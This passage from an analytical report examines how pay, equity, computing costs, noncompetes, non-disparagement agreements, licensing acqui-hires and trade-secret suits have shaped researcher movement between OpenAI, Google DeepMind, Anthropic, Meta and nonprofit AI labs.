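But the accounts show only what OpenAI paid its staff, not what it would have cost to hire the people who refused. If all 113 employees in 2018 had earned the $800,000 that Facebook paid Tulloch, that year's payroll would have been about $90 million. OpenAI raised only about $133 million in donations over five years. This estimate of the payroll is too high because many of the 113 were not star researchers, but donations on that scale still could not have paid market rates for long.

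Computing was a much larger problem. According to OpenAI (2024), its founders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. That July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would cost less than $10 billion in total, according to emails OpenAI published. Altman thought at the time that donations could raise tens of millions of dollars, while Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions.

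### A stake with a ceiling

The partnership that OpenAI created in March 2019 limited returns on investment. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Employees received what OpenAI called "startup-like equity", which was also capped, but the cap did not apply to salaries. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing and for attracting and keeping talented people. Altman told a conference that October that OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Fortune, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, 2019).

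The new arrangement created the link between research and personal wealth that Altman had tried to avoid in 2015, since employees would gain, up to the ceiling, if OpenAI made money. The partnership had some protection because only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Two of the founders had already noticed how the prospect of shares affected their own judgement. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman about their negotiations over a for-profit company, and admitted that they had not challenged Musk's demand for control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" This is unusually direct evidence that money can distract people from a mission. Local News Matters reported that Brockman had also asked himself in his journal that August, "Financially,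 what will take me to 1B?" He testified in 2026 that the mission was his first priority, which may be true, since someone can put a mission first and still want money.

The rules on directors' stakes did not limit the influence of staff. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, which it did. Many of them trusted Altman or distrusted the board, but they also had money at risk, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. Victor reported in *OpenAI's New Weapon in Talent War With Google* that recruiters had been using the sale to court Google's researchers with packages worth millions of dollars. New hires would receive shares at the existing valuation of $27 billion, so an award of $3 million would be worth about $9 million after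 the sale.

Salary is a poor measure of total pay at such a company. A salary cap of $250,000 would not have affected Brockman, whom OpenAI's for-profit side paid $65,000 in 2023, according to the nonprofit's tax return. The stake he held at the time later grew to the $30 billion that Musk's lawyer asked him about at the trial.

OpenAI removed the ceiling on returns in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and everyone with a stake now holds ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the change allows the company to "raise capital and attract and retain the talent needed". After the change, the nonprofit held 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and investors and current and former employees the other 47 per cent.

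Earlier explanations put more weight on capital. In a post quoted by DeLong, OpenAI's board wrote that investors "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity". Its chair gave the same reason for the change (Taylor, in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*).

### What witnesses said in 2026

Musk's suit came to trial in April 2026, and much of the testimony was about why OpenAI had moved away from its nonprofit form. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that the founders had wanted a for-profit company both to attract top talent and to raise large sums. Witnesses from OpenAI and Microsoft talked mainly about computing. Sutskever told the jury that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer" (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*), and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said OpenAI had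 wanted giant data centres.

David Schizer, a law professor who once ran a large nonprofit, testified for Musk that people who work for charities customarily accept less than they could earn elsewhere because they understand that the mission is the goal. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* contrasts this with the founders' apparent belief that the mission alone would never attract the best researchers. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but the custom he described is real, particularly in classic charities. However, the usual sacrifice is much smaller than the one a researcher may face at an AI laboratory. The average worker gives up about 1 per cent of pay by choosing a nonprofit, whereas Zaremba's pay at OpenAI in 2017 was about 60 per cent below Facebook's earlier offer.

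OpenAI's expert Daniel Hemel replied that 92 of the 100 largest American charities have for-profit subsidiaries, according to Local News Matters. His example was a trust that runs a school for poor children and owns the chocolate maker Hershey. OpenAI's structure was therefore not unusual. But Hershey can pay its managers well without changing what the school teaches, whereas OpenAI's subsidiary does the work that the charity was set up to do.

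Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted that its commercial products required so much computing but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. A charity could work towards that by studying safety or advising governments, with far fewer computers. If it has to build the most advanced systems itself, as the founders believed, it needs billions of dollars.

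No court has ruled on any of this, because the jury found only that Musk had sued too late. His lawyer said there were strong grounds for an appeal.

### Did pay or computing break the nonprofit?

On the available figures, donations could not have covered computing costs of billions of dollars a year, even if every researcher had worked for nothing. Researchers' pay better explains why OpenAI gave its staff stakes, because the company could have sold capped returns to investors and still paid employees only salaries. But stakes also let a company save cash for computers, so they do not prove that researchers would have left without them.

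Hiring records could help separate the two explanations. Suppose half of the researchers who received offers from OpenAI accepted before March 2019 and 70 per cent accepted afterwards, while the rate at DeepMind did not change. That would suggest the financial stakes mattered. But Microsoft's $1 billion investment, announced in July 2019, could also explain the rise, because researchers want access to large computers. The most useful records would therefore be from the four months in between, along with the reasons people gave for refusing.

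The founders' budgets from 2017 would also help by showing how much of the planned money was for salaries. According to notes of a conversation that August, Brockman and Sutskever thought that a data centre alone would cost about $100 million, and they worried that the proposed pool of shares for employees was too small.

A better test would be a laboratory that had all the computing power it wanted but could not offer its researchers shares. If they stayed, pay would look much less important.

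### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to hire researchers from its rivals for a new team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that only a few people in leadership roles had received offers of that size, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. Altman also said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, but at least eight of its researchers joined Meta within weeks. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory.

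In response, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was reconsidering their pay, and in August it gave special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. The Verge reported that these ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. By the end of the year, according to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

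Anthropic reportedly refused to match offers individually. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that the company sets pay by level, and that it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Meta had happened to choose them. He said many employees had turned Meta down and some had refused to talk to it. At least two employees left for Meta.

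Amodei's refusal suggests that a company can keep most of its researchers without matching every bid, but it doesn't show that they would have stayed for a charity's salary. Anthropic's staff were not on limited pay, since they held shares in a company whose valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September. An employee with $5 million in shares at the first price would have had about $15 million six months later. Anthropic also had unusually high retention before Meta started bidding. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in a May 2025 report that 80 per cent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI.

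Tulloch, whom Brockman had tried to recruit in 2016, received one of the largest reported offers. By 2025 he had left OpenAI to help found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered him a package that could be worth $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed that description. He refused that summer but joined Meta in October. Money did not always keep people either, as two researchers who had moved from OpenAI to Meta went back within about a month.

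### Institutes and universities with real limits

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models for dangers, advertised research posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills. The top figure, about $195,000, was almost exactly the limit on most American federal salaries that year and about an eighth of the average stock award at OpenAI.

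The institute still attracted some senior people. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. It could offer them influence over government policy and the chance to test models from several companies, which no single laboratory can offer. However, a few prominent recruits do not show how many others refused, and testing models is different work from building them. Some people may also accept a low salary for two years but not for a whole career.

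Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. A new administration with different views on AI safety had just taken office, so her departure is weak evidence about pay.

Universities cannot match companies' pay, but they often let professors earn money elsewhere. Pieter Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, received $658,077 from OpenAI in 2017, according to ProPublica. Such arrangements can keep a professor connected to a university, but they take up some of the professor's time. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after AI professors left for industry, students from their universities founded fewer AI start-ups.

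The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its models with the data and code behind them. As a charity, it cannot give its researchers shares in itself. Matt Deitke, who led one of its best-known projects in his early twenties, left to help found a start-up. In 2025 he turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years, according to the New York Times. That was more than any nonprofit could have paid and more than most companies would have offered.

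The Allen Institute has found a way to get more computing without selling shares. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to a project the institute leads, which will build open models for scientists. That is about $30 million a year, roughly what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2018. That money can support useful research, but it would not pay for the computers that the largest companies use, even if the institute's staff worked without pay.

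## Have exit restrictions kept researchers inside AI laboratories?

The Allen Institute can offer its researchers neither shares nor the largest computers. Google DeepMind has Google's money and computers, and in Britain it can use noncompetes. In its company accounts for 2024, DeepMind (2025) gives its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and describes its business as research and development for other companies in the group owned by Alphabet, Google's profit-seeking parent.

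### Up to a year of paid leave

DeepMind's noncompetes became widely known in the spring of 2025. They commonly lasted six months, and up to a year for some senior researchers, who were still paid but could not work for a competitor. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) quotes Google's defence that its contracts are "in line with market standards" and that it uses noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests", wording that echoes the test British courts apply.

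One former employee complained that a year is "forever in AI" and asked who would want to hire somebody who could not start for that long. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that every week someone at DeepMind contacted him "in despair" about notice periods and noncompetes. He was a competitor with jobs to fill, so he had an interest in attacking these clauses. But if his account is right, they were delaying people who wanted to leave.

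Suppose half of what a researcher knows about her laboratory's current work goes out of date every six months. A rival that waits six months for her gets half of that knowledge, and one that waits a year gets a quarter. The extra six months are therefore valuable to DeepMind and make her less attractive to the rival.

Some of what she offers lasts much longer. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other scientists. A year's leave hardly reduces these, and during that year she doesn't use them to advance any organisation's mission.

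Some London researchers considered moving to California, just as some Michigan inventors had moved to states that did not enforce noncompetes. Since 2023, California's ban on noncompetes has also covered agreements signed elsewhere. But a researcher on garden leave is still an employee, so moving there might not free her to work for a competitor before her notice ends.

### Who left in 2026

Several of DeepMind's best-known researchers left in 2026.

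| Researcher | Known for | Left | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Silver | AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go | January | Ineffable Intelligence, his London start-up |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-leading Gemini, Google's main AI model | June | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | June | Anthropic |
| Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold | Summer | Anthropic |
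| Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Dean was chief scientist | August | Discovery Loop, their start-up |

Silver founded a competing laboratory in the same city without waiting a year after leaving DeepMind. Kahn (2026) reports in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that he had been on sabbatical and never formally returned. His company was formed in November 2025, and he became a director on January 16, 2026, the month in which DeepMind told staff he was leaving. Google may have waived his noncompete, counted the sabbatical towards it or never had one with him. The start-up later raised $1.1 billion.

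Jumper, Adler and Pritzel worked in London, so noncompetes could have delayed their start at Anthropic but could not have stopped them from resigning. The announcement of a move doesn't show when someone may begin work. Shazeer and Dean worked in California, where Google could not have enforced a noncompete against them.

### What the fall in arrivals per departure shows

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in the second quarter of 2023 about 12 such people joined DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about 2. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

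So at least 60 per cent of the leavers joined direct competitors, which noncompetes are meant to prevent or delay. But the fall in the ratio does not show that the noncompetes failed, because it can have two quite different causes. These invented figures show both:

| | Arrivals | Departures | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At first | 240 | 20 | 12 |
| Hiring slows | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| More people leave | 240 | 120 | 2 |

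The ratio can fall to 2 because hiring slows, even if resignations don't rise. DeepMind's share of the companies' research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa did fall, from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Much of that may reflect expansion by its competitors, and DeepMind's staff still grew by about 27 per cent a year. The noncompetes could even have lowered the ratio by discouraging applicants.

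The figures also combine staff in Britain with staff in countries where the clauses cannot be enforced. Zeki compiled them in August, before the third quarter had ended. Most importantly, the figures have no comparison group. Without noncompetes, the ratio might have fallen to 1. A better study would compare London researchers who had signed a noncompete with colleagues on the same projects in California, before and after outside offers improved. It would still have to account for California having more rival employers.

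Laboratories that cannot use noncompetes have had higher ratios. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Fast growth explains part of this. If g is a laboratory's yearly growth and R its ratio of arrivals to departures, the share of its initial staff that it loses in a year is

g / (R − 1).

Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152 per cent a year, which implies that it lost about 7 per cent of its initial staff. OpenAI's grew by about 97 per cent, which implies a loss of about 21 per cent. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025. For DeepMind, whose ratio changed so much, the same calculation gives anything from 2.5 to 27 per cent. But noncompetes can't explain why OpenAI seems to have lost people about three times as fast as Anthropic, since both are in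 San Francisco, under the same law.

The losses from the AlphaFold team also look less dramatic as a yearly rate. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2 names 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. That is about 11 per cent a year, though those who left may include the people DeepMind least wanted to lose.

### What the leavers wanted

Money was one reason. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and people who joined beforehand hoped to become very rich. Google could not offer the same prospect because its shares already trade publicly. It gave some staff large retention bonuses and had earlier raised pay in response to Meta's offers.

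*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) also reports accounts of burnout and frustration at falling behind. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Google replied that the field was intensely competitive and that other researchers had publicly said they were excited about their work.

Other complaints were about the laboratory's purpose. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In 2025 DeepMind tightened its publication rules and began holding back some commercially sensitive papers for six months. The embargo keeps knowledge from competitors, as a noncompete does, but Zeki's researchers think it may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish.

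In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US defence department use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, spent months trying to change the company's position, then resigned in June and said the deal was the trigger. A noncompete would restrict Turner in the same way as a colleague who left to get shares in another company.

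Freedom to leave can also make a job easier to accept. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025, said he wanted to influence the design of advanced models before their release. He also said that if everything at Anthropic turned out to be terrible, he could leave after two months. A one-year noncompete would have made joining much riskier.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

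Californian laboratories rely mainly on shares to keep their staff. Until 2024, OpenAI also used shares to keep former staff quiet.

OpenAI's employees earned their stakes in the company gradually. Employees normally keep vested stakes when they leave, but OpenAI claimed in its documents that it could cancel them, and it told leavers to sign a release if they wanted to keep theirs. The release barred them from criticising OpenAI for life. Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that even admitting the agreement existed would break it, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Some leavers had only a week to decide. The terms had been in use since at least 2019, according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*.

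An ordinary forfeiture clause penalises people for joining a competitor. Under OpenAI's terms, someone with a vested stake worth $3 million could join Anthropic and keep the stake if she signed the exit agreement and stayed silent, but she risked losing all of it for a single critical post. The agreements therefore did little to keep anyone at OpenAI. Business Insider reported that a Californian employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested shares "egregious and unusual".

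Piper revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Days later, Vox published documents in which senior executives, reportedly including Altman, approved the power to cancel shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* notes that most leavers had given in and signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

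On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested stakes and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement term from its exit papers and released former employees from it, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

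### Does silence protect a mission or hide drift?

One argument for restricting what former staff say is that people may argue more openly in meetings if they don't expect a colleague to publish the argument later. Another is that an unfair attack can drive away a laboratory's donors and recruits, and the laboratory may be unable to answer without revealing secrets. However, confidentiality agreements already cover secrets and defamation law covers damaging falsehoods, so a non-disparagement term mostly adds the power to suppress true statements and honest opinions.

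It can also harm a laboratory that has kept to its mission. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a laboratory has drifted. Suppose also that, if people who leave are free to speak, 80 per cent of them would criticise a laboratory that had drifted and 20 per cent would criticise one that hadn't.

| What the outsider observes | Estimated chance of drift |
|---|---:|
| A free leaver criticises the laboratory | 80% |
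| A free leaver stays silent | 20% |
| A leaver who has signed stays silent | 50% |

A laboratory that has drifted from its mission benefits from the agreement, because it usually avoids the 80 per cent. The agreement hurts a laboratory that has kept to its mission, because outsiders can no longer treat former employees' silence as evidence in its favour. That laboratory would do better to release them from the agreement so that outsiders can see how few complain.

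Former employees who testify about a laboratory have interests of their own. In April 2025, twelve people who had worked at OpenAI asked a judge for permission to file a brief in Musk's suit. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic people, and that the exit agreements had made him doubt its leaders' sincerity. Markov worked for Anthropic, a direct competitor, but he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that he stood to lose money if Musk won because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit was staying and its mission would not change. Under the old exit terms, a statement like Markov's could have put his shares at risk.

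The agreements could not hide everything that was changing at OpenAI. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) described how people with backgrounds in products, sales and marketing were arriving while early researchers left, which anyone who followed the company's hiring could see. Jan Leike, who had jointly led its research on controlling superhuman AI, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders could less easily see the internal decisions that a board or regulator most needs to hear about, such as OpenAI's failure to give Leike's team the computing power it had promised.

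DeepMind had a similar dispute in November 2026. Some of its London employees have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google says it does not enforce the clause against former staff and has changed its terms for new hires, but it has not rewritten the old contracts. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. One employee argued that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

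The clause may work even if Google never uses it, just as some workers obey noncompetes that no court would uphold. British law voids any term that stops a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure. That protection covers only certain kinds of wrongdoing and depends on whom the worker tells, so an engineer who thinks DeepMind is moving too fast can't count on it.

Confidentiality rules can also discourage criticism. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material (Riley, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, 2026). The three said their dismissals could deter staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026). A laboratory has to keep some secrets, but it could name outside evaluators with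 whom staff may discuss them.

### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A company that wants to hire a whole team can pay the team's employer to release them. In May 2026, Google DeepMind agreed to hire more than 20 researchers from the start-up Contextual AI, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela. It also agreed to pay the start-up roughly $100 million and license its technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

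Such deals avoid most of the restrictions in employment contracts. A noncompete or confidentiality agreement is a promise to the employer, who can waive it for a price. The licence lets the researchers keep using inventions they had assigned to the start-up. The start-up still exists and can pass the payment on to its investors, but it may have few people left who can develop the technology. If the whole $100 million had been for the researchers, it would have come to about $5 million or a little less each, not counting their new salaries.

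Because the buyer doesn't acquire the company, it may also hope to avoid a merger review. But in 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's team counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

These deals don't guarantee that people will stay. Shazeer is one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google paid more than $2 billion in 2024 to bring him and part of his team back from his start-up, Character.AI. He left for OpenAI less than two years later, though Google kept its licence.

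A nonprofit laboratory could lose its know-how in the same way, because exit restrictions protect its mission only while the board refuses to waive them for money. The board could accept $100 million for a licence and release the laboratory's 20 best researchers without anyone breaking a contract. An asset lock would probably not prevent the deal, since the laboratory would still own its inventions and would have to use the money for its purpose.

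### Suing over trade secrets

Laboratories that can't stop researchers from leaving can still sue those who take trade secrets. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers think companies are turning to these suits because of competition for engineers and limited legal protection for AI technology. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights, training data and unpublished methods can qualify.

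Trade-secret suits work best when someone has copied files. In 2017 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, accused Uber of using designs that an engineer had downloaded before he left Waymo. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. In 2025 Musk's company xAI accused a former engineer of taking files before he was due to join OpenAI. A California judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, which had much the same effect as a noncompete.

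xAI's suit against OpenAI itself went worse, because it did not identify any misconduct by the company. Californian courts also refuse to assume that someone will inevitably use old secrets in a similar new job, so a laboratory there needs evidence of actual or threatened misuse.

Trade secret law, unlike a noncompete, lets a laboratory choose which knowledge to protect. Publishing a method ends its protection as a secret. A laboratory that wants competitors to adopt its safety techniques can therefore publish those techniques, keep its model weights secret and sue anyone who steals the weights.
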